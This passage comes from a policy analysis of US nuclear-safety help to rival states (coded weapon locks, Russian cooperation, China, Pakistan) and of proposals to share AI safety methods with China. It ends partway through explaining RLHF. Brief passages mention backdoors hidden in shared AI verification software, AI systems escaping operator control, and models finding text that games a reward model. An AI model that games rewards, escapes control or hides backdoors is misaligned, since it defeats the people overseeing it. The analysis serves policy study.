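Russian experts describe the access to nuclear sites as one-sided. Anatoly Dyakov, a Moscow arms control researcher, says in *Russia to safeguard its own nuclear facilities without American help* (Ibragimova 2015) that the United States had turned down Russian requests to visit its facilities. Bunn says that Russian experts visited nearly all the major sites of the American weapons complex. Both accounts may be partly right, because the Russians went as guests, while the Americans came to check how Russia had used American money.

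Liability explains less about why the work ended than its prominence in the negotiations suggests. According to Bunn, the 1992 terms made Russia responsible even for deliberate sabotage by American staff. Under the 2013 agreement, Inside Defense reported, Russia could make a claim if it believed an American had meant to cause harm, and could go to court if 90 days of talks failed. Washington could have offered this modest concession years earlier. But Russia kept its Ministry of Defence out of the new agreement even after getting the concession, so something else must have mattered more.

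By 2012 Russia had enough money of its own to refuse American help on terms it disliked. In the 1990s it would accept help "on practically any terms", Andrei Baklitsky of the PIR Center, a Moscow research group, told Ibragimova. By the Russian Foreign Ministry's count, CTR had brought the country about $5 billion since 1992. Russia's own programme for nuclear and radiation safety had a budget of $5.85 billion for 2008 to 2015 alone, according to *Russia's Nuclear Security Policy* (2015), a Stanley Foundation paper by the Moscow analyst Anton Khlopkov. Most of that went on old fuel, waste and disused buildings, though some paid for better protection at sites such as the Luch institute.

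In December 2014, the month Russia gave notice, Congress withheld the $92.3 million the Energy Department had requested for securing nuclear material in Russia. This decision did not cause the break, though it might have caused one later. Roth points out that money left over from earlier years would still have paid for a good deal of work if Russia had allowed it.

The Russian experts whom Ibragimova interviewed said the Ukraine crisis had only hastened a decision that Moscow was going to make anyway. The events of 2012 and 2013 support this claim for the military sites. The claim is weaker for Rosatom's sites, because in 2013 Russia had agreed to continue the work there and had signed up for joint research. Because of the crisis, the two countries probably lost about four years of planned work and an equal partnership that might have replaced the aid.

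Roth is not surprised that when Washington cut off the cooperation Russia valued, Russia responded by ending the kind Washington valued. The timing fits this explanation, but the United States had also shelved a civil nuclear agreement with Russia over the 2008 war in Georgia, and the security work continued. By 2014 Russia needed the help less and Putin trusted Washington less, so a similar sanction could do more damage. If Washington had spared the scientists' exchanges, Rosatom might have kept cooperating for a while, but the Ministry of Defence would not have returned.

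### Did Russia keep up the equipment?

Bellona quotes David Huizenga, who led the American delegation in December 2014, as saying that Russian officials told the Americans several times that Russia would finish the work itself. The United States had been budgeting about $100 million a year for nuclear security and nonproliferation in Russia, an amount Moscow could afford.

It was less clear whether Russia would choose to spend the money. In 2006, staff at several Russian sites told American officials they doubted they could maintain the new systems without help. Some American equipment had already fallen into disrepair, and Roth writes that Russia had not increased its own funding at sites where American money had stopped. In 2013, the Pentagon told Congress that the upkeep problem was still unresolved.

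Khlopkov gives a more favourable account, describing Russian measures that did not depend on American money. Russia tightened its rules on accounting for nuclear material in 2012, and in February 2014 Putin set up a new system for supervising security at military nuclear sites. Rosatom had security plans to 2020 for each of its facilities and tested them in exercises with the security service and other agencies.

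But Roth points out that the rules did not require sites to run the kind of analysis that would reveal small thefts over a long period, like the engineer's thefts of uranium at Luch. Corruption was also a danger. In 2010 Russia removed the commander of a weapons storage site who had reportedly stolen American money meant for security. Rosatom dismissed 68 executives and 208 middle managers over corruption between 2009 and 2012, which suggests that the problem was large and that Rosatom was acting on it.

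Outsiders can no longer check much of this. The Moscow Times (2016) wrote of a "two year information gap" about Russian nuclear security. Unless Rosatom has let Americans back in without announcing it, the gap is now about twelve years long at most of its sites. Satellite pictures can reveal some problems. In early 2005 the White House showed the Russian defence minister pictures of weaknesses at weapon stores, including trees that had fallen across fences. After returning home, he asked the general in charge, who confirmed that some of the concerns were valid. But satellites can't show whether anyone inside is weighing the plutonium, and there is no longer a joint programme through which Russian officials might confirm a problem.

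The Americans also lost the benefit of Russian expertise when the work ended. According to the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, Russian experts in the 1990s found a bug in American accounting software that could make nuclear material disappear from the records.

### What survived, and contact since 2022

After 2014, the United States still worked with Russia's nuclear regulator and a few institutes outside Rosatom. The two countries also kept moving highly enriched uranium to Russia from Soviet-built research reactors in other countries. They had moved about 2,150 kilograms by March 2015, and Bunn wrote in 2021 that the removals were still going on. The removals probably continued because Russia was recovering fuel it had supplied and because no American had to inspect a Russian site.

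The weapons scientists fared worse, because from February 2014 both governments refused to let them meet or attend each other's conferences. Two years later, Hecker wrote in the epilogue to *Doomed to Cooperate* that the scientists' goodwill toward each other still existed but that the two governments would have to nurture it. The governments have not done so, and the scientists are getting old; one who was 40 at the joint tests of 1988 is now 78.

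Policy experts have kept in touch more easily. Russian and American specialists jointly prepared PIR Center's book *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2024) after a series of "Track 2.5" meetings, where officials and outside experts talk informally. The book came out almost two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Track 2.5 meetings keep some people on the two sides acquainted, but they cannot replace engineers who know each other's equipment.

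Official contact shrank further with the war. In November 2022 the director of the CIA met his Russian counterpart in Ankara to warn against using nuclear weapons, but this was crisis management rather than work on securing nuclear material. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's part in New START, the 2010 treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In October 2025 Putin signed a law withdrawing from the plutonium agreement he had suspended in 2016.

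New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, mainly blames the war and American worries that China's growing arsenal would leave the United States with too few weapons. The treaty limited the size of the two arsenals and did not cover protecting them from theft, but its inspections had been the last regular occasion for either country's officials to examine the other's nuclear forces.

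Neither government would be likely to publicize talks about guarding its nuclear material while the war continues, so the lack of public reports does not prove that there are no talks. Some of the legal basis for resuming cooperation may also still exist, since an undated entry on the U.S. Department of Energy's website lists the 2013 research agreement as "Active".

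## Why some transfers worked and others did not

In 1962 and 1963, at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, Moscow learned about coded locks from just a speech and some conversations at conferences. American and Russian engineers later worked together for over twenty years, but their governments still ended the work. Neither good relations nor long contact alone explains these outcomes. The cases also differ in how directly the help involved the warhead.

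| Recipient | What the United States or its partners shared | How closely tied to the weapon | Earlier contact between experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The general idea of the lock (PAL) | Inside the warhead, but only a description | Slight, mainly Pugwash meetings | Soviet locks by the 1980s; American influence unproven |
| France, from 1971 | Missile help, safety talks, perhaps negative guidance on warheads | Very close | Slight at first | Better missiles; little evidence on safety |
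| Soviet Union, 1988 | A way to measure test yields | Beside the device, with protected instruments | Some, mainly seismologists | Both tests measured; treaty in force in 1990 |
| Russia, 1992–2013 | Blankets, railcars, storage, dismantling equipment | Outside the warhead | Slight | Large reductions, some wasted projects |
| Russia, 1994–2014 | Protection and accounting for bomb material | Separate from the warhead | Strong, from joint tests and physics | Better protection at many sites |
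| Russia, 1994–2005 | Warhead safety principles and monitoring | Close, with no American parts inside | Strong | Over 100 projects; some new Russian rules |
| Owners of Soviet-designed reactors | Equipment, training, emergency instructions | None | Slight before 1989 | Better-trained crews; overall effect unmeasured |
| China, 1982–99 | Methods of guarding material; no locks | Separate from the warhead | Long but thin | A demonstration room, then a break |
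| Pakistan, 2001–07 | Fences, detectors, training; no locks | Around storage sites | Very slight | Probably better guarding, which nobody could audit |

No rival is publicly known to have put an American part inside a warhead. Rivals usually did receive help that stayed outside the warhead, but this doesn't show that the help made anyone safer. Any accidents and thefts it prevented are much harder to count than the blankets and fences delivered.

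### What the giver gains and loses

Early writers on the subject mostly looked at the giver's choice of whether to help. In a 1993 chapter on assistance to new nuclear states, Steven Miller, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, weighed the chance of preventing accidents, theft and unauthorised use against the damage to nonproliferation policy and the risks of making a new arsenal more usable and giving away secrets. The balance differs between recipients, so this reasoning leads to case-by-case decisions.

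A simple inequality, which is not Miller's own, shows how the parts fit together. A government should help if

r × H > N + A + S

Here r is the reduction in the probability of a disaster, and H is the harm the disaster would do. N is the damage to nonproliferation, A is the added danger if the recipient keeps its weapons at higher readiness, and S is the damage from any leaked secrets.

For the Soviet Union in 1962, N and S were both close to zero, because Moscow already had a large arsenal and a magazine had described the lock. Even a small r could justify the speech, unless A was large. For Pakistan in 2001, N was much higher, and S was also higher because the locks had become more complicated. Fences had a much lower S than locks, so it made sense to send fences and withhold locks.

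In *More Will Be Worse*, the political scientist Scott Sagan supported sharing technology that improves safety and security without making nuclear forces readier for use. He thought a broad policy of making new arsenals safer could backfire if it persuaded their owners that they could run large forces on high alert. He didn't want new nuclear states to copy the superpowers' Cold War arsenals, even with the superpowers' safety equipment. A fence easily meets his condition, but a coded lock may not, because it could make owners more willing to keep weapons on alert.

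Two papers by American officers suggest that the United States was much more willing to help make nuclear arsenals safer in states whose weapons it had already accepted. In *Safety, Security, and Stability*, Collins, Durham-Ruiz and colleagues (1995) wrote that the United States had refused to give such help to proliferating countries, and wanted that to change. They had India, Pakistan and Israel in mind. A year later, Frketic and colleagues wrote that the United States had given such help before, and successfully, but their precedents were Britain, France and the Soviet Union.

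Those were not necessarily the states that needed help most. Feaver (2014), in *Proliferation theory and nonproliferation practice*, points out that denying technology to a would-be nuclear state forces it to develop weapons in great secrecy and with minimal testing. Frketic and colleagues add that economic sanctions can strain a new nuclear state's resources and so make its weapons less safe. In the inequality, r may therefore be largest in the countries where N is largest.

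Frketic and colleagues also hoped that safety aid would give Washington leverage it could later use to slow or reverse a weapons programme. Pakistan's case gives little support for this, because the country took the help, turned away the auditors and kept enlarging its arsenal. The same study warned that an offer could also antagonise other countries, since Japan and South Korea might see help to North Korea as a hostile act.

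Cost-benefit reasoning fits most of the American decisions, but the fit is weak evidence because nobody measured r or N, and an analyst who knows the decision can always choose values that produce it. The reasoning also leaves out the recipient's decision. Soviet negotiators showed no interest in learning more about locks around 1971, and Pakistani officers feared a hidden off switch, so an American offer would not have been enough in either case.

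### Feaver and Niou's model

A game between the two governments brings the recipient in. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, gave the United States three choices when a state defies the nonproliferation rules. It can keep condemning the programme and hope the state gives it up, attack it, or accept it and help with safety. The right choice depends on three things:

- whether the United States is a "purist" or a "pragmatist" about proliferation;
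- how large the other state is, whether it is a friend or an enemy, and how much risk it will run;
- how far it has got, from having no weapon yet, through having one it has not deployed, to deploying and finally full deployment.

So the model does not recommend help, or rule it out, for every new nuclear state. Feaver and Niou examined the case of a small enemy, such as North Korea, as a signalling game, in which each side's actions affect what the other believes about it. North Korea prefers the equilibrium in which the United States never attacks, whatever type of government it has. The United States prefers the one in which North Korea never deploys, whatever type North Korea is. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing its own alone.)

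An example with invented numbers shows why beliefs matter. Suppose deploying weapons is worth 2 to the small state if nobody attacks, deploying and being attacked is worth −8, and not deploying is worth 0. If the state puts the chance of attack at p, deploying is worth 2(1 − p) − 8p, or 2 − 10p. It will therefore deploy if p is below 20 per cent.

An American government that would never attack therefore has a reason to keep its intentions unclear. If it offers locks before the weapons are deployed, it may reveal that it has decided to live with them, and the perceived chance of an attack drops. Once deployment is complete, an offer weakens deterrence much less. On this logic, offering the same device can be harmful before deployment but sensible afterward.

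North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and later built an arsenal. The United States did not attack it or give it locks for its weapons, which is close to the outcome North Korea was expected to prefer.

Among the cases here, the model applies best to Pakistan. In 1998 the Clinton administration still hoped to disarm Pakistan and withheld help, as a purist would. The Bush administration had given up that hope and was more pragmatic. But the model treats assistance as a single option, so it cannot explain why Pakistan got helicopters and detectors but no locks. France, China and the Soviet Union already had their weapons when the question of help came up, so the early phases of the model do not apply to them.

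### Ding's explanation

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argued that a successful transfer takes more than a willing giver. Some safety devices are simple enough to pass on as an idea, but others depend on tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and mostly learn by working together.

Trust matters much more for sharing complex devices than simple ones, because fitting a complex lock to a nuclear weapon can reveal secrets on both sides. Earlier joint work on less sensitive subjects can make this risk acceptable. The experts learn who is competent and which questions are off limits, and they can vouch for each other to their own security services.

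| | Weak earlier ties | Strong earlier ties |
|---|---|---|
| Simple technology | Transfer can succeed: Soviet Union, 1960s | Transfer should succeed: none of the four cases |
| Complex technology | Transfer likely to fail: China and Pakistan | Transfer can succeed: Russia after the Cold War |

Ding used archives and 20 interviews to compare the four cases. In his reading, Soviet engineers could use the news about American locks because the early lock was basic. By the time of the Chinese and Pakistani cases, the locks were far more complex, and neither country's experts had close enough ties with the Americans. Russia's weapons scientists had such ties, so the two sides could work on complex warhead safety.

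The interviews matter because people in this field avoided writing things down. They are also biased, since scientists who spent years building friendships abroad are inclined to think those friendships mattered. The archives help correct for this bias, but they contain the least about what the recipients did with the assistance.

The Chinese case is the weakest fit. Washington rejected the 1982 request on legal grounds, before anyone knew whether Chinese and American engineers could work together. If Washington had described an old lock to China or Pakistan, the device would have belonged in the "simple" row, so the complexity was partly a result of what American officials were willing to discuss.

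Ding's rating of the Chinese ties as weak is also debatable. Hecker dates scientific cooperation to the political opening of the early 1970s and says work on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety followed shortly afterwards. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme of 2014 to 2020 that built on long relationships between American and Chinese scientists. The ties were weak mainly among the people who worked on warheads. That is probably the group that matters for transferring a lock, but the theory needs a rule for which experts to count. Without one, a researcher can pick the group that fits the outcome.

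In the Soviet case, the Americans certainly got the idea across, but no one has shown that Moscow built locks because of it. If success means that a weapon became safer, the only case in the top row of Ding's table is unproven. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the history of PALs, that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. Ding has the better argument about the 1962 disclosure, because a public speech requires no relationship.

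### France and the reactors

France was not one of Ding's four cases. Its warheads and missiles were complex, and French and American weapons experts had done little work together by 1970, so on Ding's theory the early help should have struggled. The help began anyway, and the French asked for advice on warheads only after they had come to trust John Foster on missiles. That order fits the theory quite well, except that the trust grew during the transfer instead of before it.

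Negative guidance could also pass on complex knowledge without teaching it, but only if the recipient could nearly solve the problem already and would show the helper its designs. France was an ally and met both conditions. Pakistan might have met the first but not the second, because it was hiding its weapons from the Americans.

The reactors are a harder test because they are very complex and most Western and Soviet-bloc operators had barely met before 1989. Yet shift engineers were soon visiting each other's plants, and crews learned to use simulators and new emergency instructions. Ding is right about tacit knowledge here, since the staff at Khmelnytskyi needed practice as well as books, but they did not need years of earlier friendship to get that practice.

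The most likely reason is that a power reactor contains few military secrets. Operators could build trust while they worked, and an early misunderstanding would not reveal weapons secrets. This suggests revising Ding's theory to say that complexity makes close contact necessary, while secrecy makes that contact dangerous enough to require trust beforehand. In his four cases the complex technology was also secret, so they cannot separate the two effects.

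### Did trust cause the transfers?

Good relations between governments could have produced both the scientists' friendships and the transfers, in which case the scientists' trust was mostly a by-product. Gorbachev's reforms allowed the joint tests of 1988, and the end of the Cold War let the laboratory directors visit each other in 1992.

In 1994, the two governments were working through two channels in Russia at once, which helps to separate the two explanations. The official talks on nuclear material were stuck, while the laboratories quickly started work at Sarov. Relations between Washington and Moscow were the same for both channels, so they cannot explain the difference. The laboratories had other advantages, such as fewer lawyers and more freedom over small sums of money, but this is still the clearest evidence in any of the cases that trust between experts speeds up cooperation.

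Trust between scientists was not enough to sustain cooperation when governments objected. The scientists had known each other for a quarter of a century by 2014, but both governments still stopped them from meeting. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has derailed official work with China on nuclear security, although American and Chinese experts have met several times since 2018. They last met in July 2026 at the joint training centre outside Beijing. These meetings may make it easier to restart an official programme, but that has not happened yet.

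Some kinds of transfer, however, do not require good relations. Fear of another Cuban missile crisis prompted the speech about locks. Political hostility seems to do the most damage to help that requires visits, roughly as Ding's theory implies.

The Soviet collapse is a competing explanation for the Russian case. It left thousands of warheads to move, laboratory staff without pay, and a government that needed money too badly to refuse it. These conditions explain much about Cooperative Threat Reduction, including why Russia accepted terms that it rejected once it had recovered.

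Money explains the warhead safety exchange less well. The first 40 projects cost $500,000 in all, an average of $12,500 each, which was a small price for access to a superpower's weapons engineers. Rady Ilkaev also had safety in mind when he proposed the talks. But even small contracts were worth a lot in Russia in 1993, and the head of one institute admitted that money was part of the attraction.

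Without the Soviet collapse, the two sides would probably have started talking about warhead safety later and covered fewer subjects. A better test would be a confident, solvent rival whose engineers already had strong ties with American ones. Russia was close to being such a rival in 2013, when it signed the agreement on joint research between equals, but six months later it annexed Crimea.

### How much four cases can show

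Moscow was the recipient in both of Ding's successes and in neither of his failures, so the theory that help works with Moscow fits his four cases as well as his own theory does. Arsenal size fits them equally well, because the recipient's arsenal was huge in both successes and small in both failures.

Arsenal size mattered, because China and Pakistan both worried that openness would expose their few warheads to attack. France also had a small arsenal and was open with the United States, but it did not expect an American attack. Fear of the country offering help may explain the refusals just as well as a lack of trust between engineers does, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

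With so few cases, a characteristic can also easily match the outcomes perfectly by chance. Suppose a yes-or-no characteristic has nothing to do with the outcome, and each case is equally likely to have it or not. Of the 16 possible patterns across four cases, two separate the successes from the failures perfectly, so the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 8. A researcher who tried eight such characteristics could expect one perfect match.

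Ding's account is stronger because he gives a mechanism and traces it through documents and interviews. The other cases also strengthen the evidence, but less than their number suggests, because they all involve the United States, several involve the same people, and American officials based much of the Pakistani programme on the Russian one. The cases also leave out any secret help that was never revealed.

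### The contacts that spread secrets

Ding's argument leaves governments with a dilemma, because engineers can pass on secrets in the same meetings where they pass on tacit knowledge about safety. Inspecting documents cannot fully separate the two, since people explain the useful part in conversation.

Officials closely supervised the American exchange with China to try to remove the risk of secrets leaking. No one has shown that a secret leaked through the workshops, but because of the supervision Hecker lost his ties with the Chinese weapons designers, who would have been needed for any later talks about locks. The supervision also failed to protect the exchange politically.

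The Americans had the opposite problem with France, because they put fewer barriers between the experts and could not be sure afterwards what had been discussed. A government can reduce the danger by starting with subjects that matter little to weapon design, as the American and Russian laboratories did with the storage and transport of warheads. This approach takes years, and a leak or a political quarrel can end the contact before the engineers get to discuss the warhead itself.

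## Proposals to share AI safety methods with rival states

American proposals to share AI safety methods with rivals usually cite the Kennedy administration's disclosure of the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on nuclear weapons. In 2020 Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He was a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. If a rival's AI system could do damage outside the rival's borders, the United States has a reason to want that system made safer, even while trying to build a better one.

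Nobody had built such a lock when Matheny asked for one. His request went beyond his main work on the Commission, which concerned allies. On the podcast Eye on AI in May 2020, he talked about a senior national security official for AI, a working group with partner countries, and AI war games.

### From a lock to paperwork

The Commission (NSCAI) made the idea more specific in its 2021 final report. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it recommended that the Pentagon and the Energy Department fund research on ways to stop unauthorised people from using advanced autonomous weapons or reprogramming them by changing their key settings. The United States could, "if appropriate", share these methods with Russia and China, and perhaps with other countries.

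Nuclear engineers would call this use control. It does not stop a weapon from attacking the wrong target after its rightful owner switches it on. That failure is closer to the problem of AI alignment, which means making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend. The Commission proposed addressing that problem through talks in which American officials would press Russia and China to test their systems properly.

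In an endnote, the Commission named the permissive action link (PAL) as its precedent and doubted that AI had an equivalent. An equivalent would have to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised escalation without also making the AI system much better at fighting. If anyone developed one, the Commission favoured deciding case by case whether to share it.

The endnote also dates the sharing of PALs with the Soviet Union to the 1970s, about a decade too late. NSCAI's official web summary of the chapter leaves out both the endnote and the sentence about Russia and China, so anyone who read only the summary would have missed the proposal.

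Matheny became president of RAND, the research organisation, in 2022. In a January 2025 commentary, RAND also used the lock as a precedent but was more cautious. It suggested that the United States might do better to avoid technical matters with China and instead discuss how each country manages risk, where to draw "red lines" for dangerous abilities, and how to report incidents. The United States could also learn from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting.

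### Four risks in four areas

A more systematic study followed in April 2025. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four risks of working with a rival:

- The work might advance what AI systems everywhere can do. A gain of this kind, as a side effect of work on safety, is a capability externality.
- It might help the rival more than the helper, and so shrink the helper's lead.
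- It might expose secrets, including secrets about things other than AI. Two countries can hardly study how AI might attack their computer networks without discussing how those networks work.
- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They then applied the four risks to four areas of research. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and good practice. Infrastructure covers shared computers and research software, and evaluations are tests of what a system can do and how safe it is. Their judgements come out roughly like this:

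| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing secrets | Opening the way to sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if both sides check only known claims | Possible in data centres and hardware work | A backdoor could fake compliance |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choice of subject | No direct access, but states may bend standards |
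| Infrastructure | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Possible, but partners might notice | Depends on what the partners build on | Misuse of computers, tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Serious for some testing techniques | Serious for tests of hacking and similar abilities | Serious if partners get access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols the easier areas. Verification usually confirms something that one side has already stated. If a government declares how much computing power a company used to train a model, the other side can confirm the figure with a meter and learn almost nothing about how to train a better model. The recorder the Americans designed for the 1988 joint nuclear tests worked on the same principle. Bucknall and colleagues cite those tests as a precedent, along with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew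 over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution.

Verification is a fairly safe subject for joint research, but it still carries risks. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre also sees the security around them. A partner who helps design a meter for computing power could build in a way to fool it, and the suggested remedy is to develop the meter in public and pay outsiders to find flaws. The two governments also have no finished method to adopt. Mathematical proofs that software meets its specification don't yet work for language models, and work on measuring computing power is at an early stage.

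Protocols are easier to share because both sides write down what they already know, and neither has to open a data centre or hand over a model. The main difficulty is political, because governments and companies try to shape international standards to suit themselves.

Sharing evaluation methods can reveal ways to make models more capable, because testers try to draw out a model's best performance. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. A good test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure their progress. Sharing infrastructure can also be risky, because computers that run large safety experiments can train harmful systems too, although software for organising tests carries much less risk.

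The study did not claim to have found the best areas for cooperation, and it presented its list of risks as incomplete. It also did not assess the benefits of cooperation in any area, which leaves out half of the decision. In the inequality for nuclear help, this would be like estimating what secrets would leak without estimating how much the chance of a disaster would fall. The omission matters most for protocols. If both sides write down only what they already know, the risk of leaks is low, but neither side can learn much about making its systems safer.

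The ratings are also reasoned judgements, with no record of past AI exchanges to test them against. None of the 22 authors listed a Chinese institution, so the risks are mainly those a country leading in AI would worry about. Two of the 22 worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Western and Chinese scientists and so has an interest in finding subjects they can safely discuss. Verification had come up at one of those meetings, in Venice, which at least suggests that some Chinese scientists want to work on it.

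### What the two governments have done

The American and Chinese presidents did not discuss AI at a meeting until 2023. Officials from the two countries held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment the Commission had recommended seeking in 2021. Neither the meetings nor the agreement involved sharing safety methods.

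US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, a few days before Xi visited the White House. The American side proposed a way for each country to tell the other about AI incidents that affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the meeting as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

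At the summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and on a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announced both in a fact sheet late on 25 September, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Earlier that day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

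The agreement seems to rest on each government's own summary of the meeting. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes both summaries, which differ in emphasis. According to the Chinese summary, the two countries "can continue" their dialogue, should jointly prevent misuse, and must keep AI under human control. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese summary uses the term AI.

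Lonergan classes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. It doesn't provide for verification or enforcement, and it limits neither country's AI development. The classification seems right, but it also means the incident channel is very different from a PAL for AI. A government would learn from it that something had gone wrong in the other country, but not how to prevent the same failure at home.

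Even as a warning system, the channel lacked basic details. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Bucknall and colleagues had suggested a common definition of an AI incident as one low-risk subject, so the two governments could agree on at least that definition without revealing anything sensitive.

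The plan closest to sharing methods came in a speech on 10 November. Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology.

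The risk in this plan depends on what "best practices" includes. If American officials explain when a company should test a model, who should see the results and what should delay a release, they are sharing protocols. If they also share the questions they use to test a model's hacking skill, or the techniques for getting its best performance, they are sharing evaluations and taking on the risks of doing so. A cautious government would start by sharing the rules for testing and keep the tests themselves secret. But the tests would probably be more useful than the rules to a Chinese laboratory that wants to know whether its own model is dangerous.

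Trump and Xi were due to advance the dialogue at a meeting in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. The day before the summit opened, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. It is unclear whether they took place by the end of the month, or with what result. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

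Handling AI safety alongside trade gave it the attention of very senior officials, but it also ties the safety talks to the two governments' other disputes. In 1974 a quarrel over energy policy slowed American work with France on preventing nuclear accidents, and a tariff dispute could similarly slow the AI safety talks.

### American objections

RAND's main reason for caution was that methods for making AI safer often make it more capable too. A test of hacking skill can also be used to train a model to hack. Research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases led to more efficient designs. These help most where computing power is scarce, as it is in China because the United States restricts its access to advanced chips.

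RAND also applied the readiness objection to AI, comparing safety methods to seatbelts and brakes that let a driver go faster. A Chinese military that trusts its AI more may use it in more places, including some where a remaining fault could start a crisis. This worry is reasonable for weapons but weaker for a company's chatbot that hundreds of millions of people may use whether or not Americans help make it safe.

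Chinese researchers will probably find most of these methods themselves, as RAND conceded, so withholding them may only delay the discovery. But RAND argued that a lead of months could still matter, especially if progress speeds up. If laboratories came to work three times as fast, for example, a three-month lead would equal a nine-month lead today. This argument applies only to methods that are still secret, however, because leaving a published method out of an official exchange does not protect it. American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries do, and since 2017 China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety.

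Fear of theft is harder to address with a list of approved topics. Bucknall and colleagues describe how American companies set up joint ventures in China to reach its markets and talent, which gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost. The United States sometimes benefited too, as when Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced and published an important neural network design in 2015. A safety exchange would create more meetings where someone could learn a secret, although the most valuable assets, such as finished models, could stay on company computers that visitors do not need to access. An exchange could also be blamed for a leak that happened elsewhere, as the laboratory exchange with China was in 1999.

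The Commission also objected more generally that promises from Russia or China about autonomous weapons would probably be empty. Nobody could check them without reading the weapons' software, which no military would allow. This is a good argument against relying on a treaty, but a much weaker one against giving away a safety method, which can be useful even if the recipient promises nothing. Kennedy's officials, for example, described the lock without asking for a promise in return.

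### Chinese objections

Chinese officials can see an American offer of safety help as part of an effort to hold China back. The United States designed its chip restrictions explicitly to protect its advantage in AI, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". A Chinese official could easily suspect that American advice to test models for longer before release is meant to slow Chinese companies down. American officials could suspect the same of Chinese advice, since China also aims for the "commanding heights" of technology in its current five-year plan.

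Verification could be especially difficult for China to accept. Chinese nuclear experts have long argued that openness favours the stronger side, and the same may be true of data centres. An inspection that counted the advanced chips in a Chinese data centre would also show how well American chip restrictions were working. Verification, which Western researchers see as one of the safest areas for sharing, may therefore look risky to Beijing unless the method can confirm the total amount of computation without revealing which chips performed it. Some methods are meant to work with any kind of chip, but they are still only proposals.

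The two governments also want partly different things from safe AI. Both worry about miscalculation and escalation, but Lonergan notes that China also sees AI as a possible threat to Communist Party rule. RAND points out that the training that makes a model follow American values can also make it follow party ideology. An American official might reasonably refuse to help with that, while a Chinese official might regard it as an ordinary part of making a model safe. Cooperation would be easier on dangers that both governments fear, such as a system that escapes its operators' control.

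Chinese engineers would also have reason to check American safety software for hidden functions, just as Pakistani officers feared that an American lock for nuclear weapons would contain an off switch. Publishing the code would help, because Chinese engineers could read it and write their own version. American and Russian engineers ended up with a similar arrangement in the 1990s, when they tested each other's warhead monitors but Russia kept its own.

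## Differences between nuclear weapon locks and AI alignment methods

The call for a "Permissive Action Link for AI" assumes that some AI safety method resembles the coded lock (PAL) closely enough that a government could give it to a rival without losing much. Most AI alignment methods differ from the lock in ways that change what the giver loses or what the recipient gains.

### Some alignment methods make a model more useful

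A PAL has no effect on the size of the explosion. Many alignment methods, by contrast, make an AI system better at its job. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the American company OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Such a model may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions often continue that way. The training then runs roughly like this:

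1. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them.
3. The developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people ranked higher.
4. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.
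5. During this step, a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the version trained by imitation. Without it, the model may find strange text that scores well but that no person would want.

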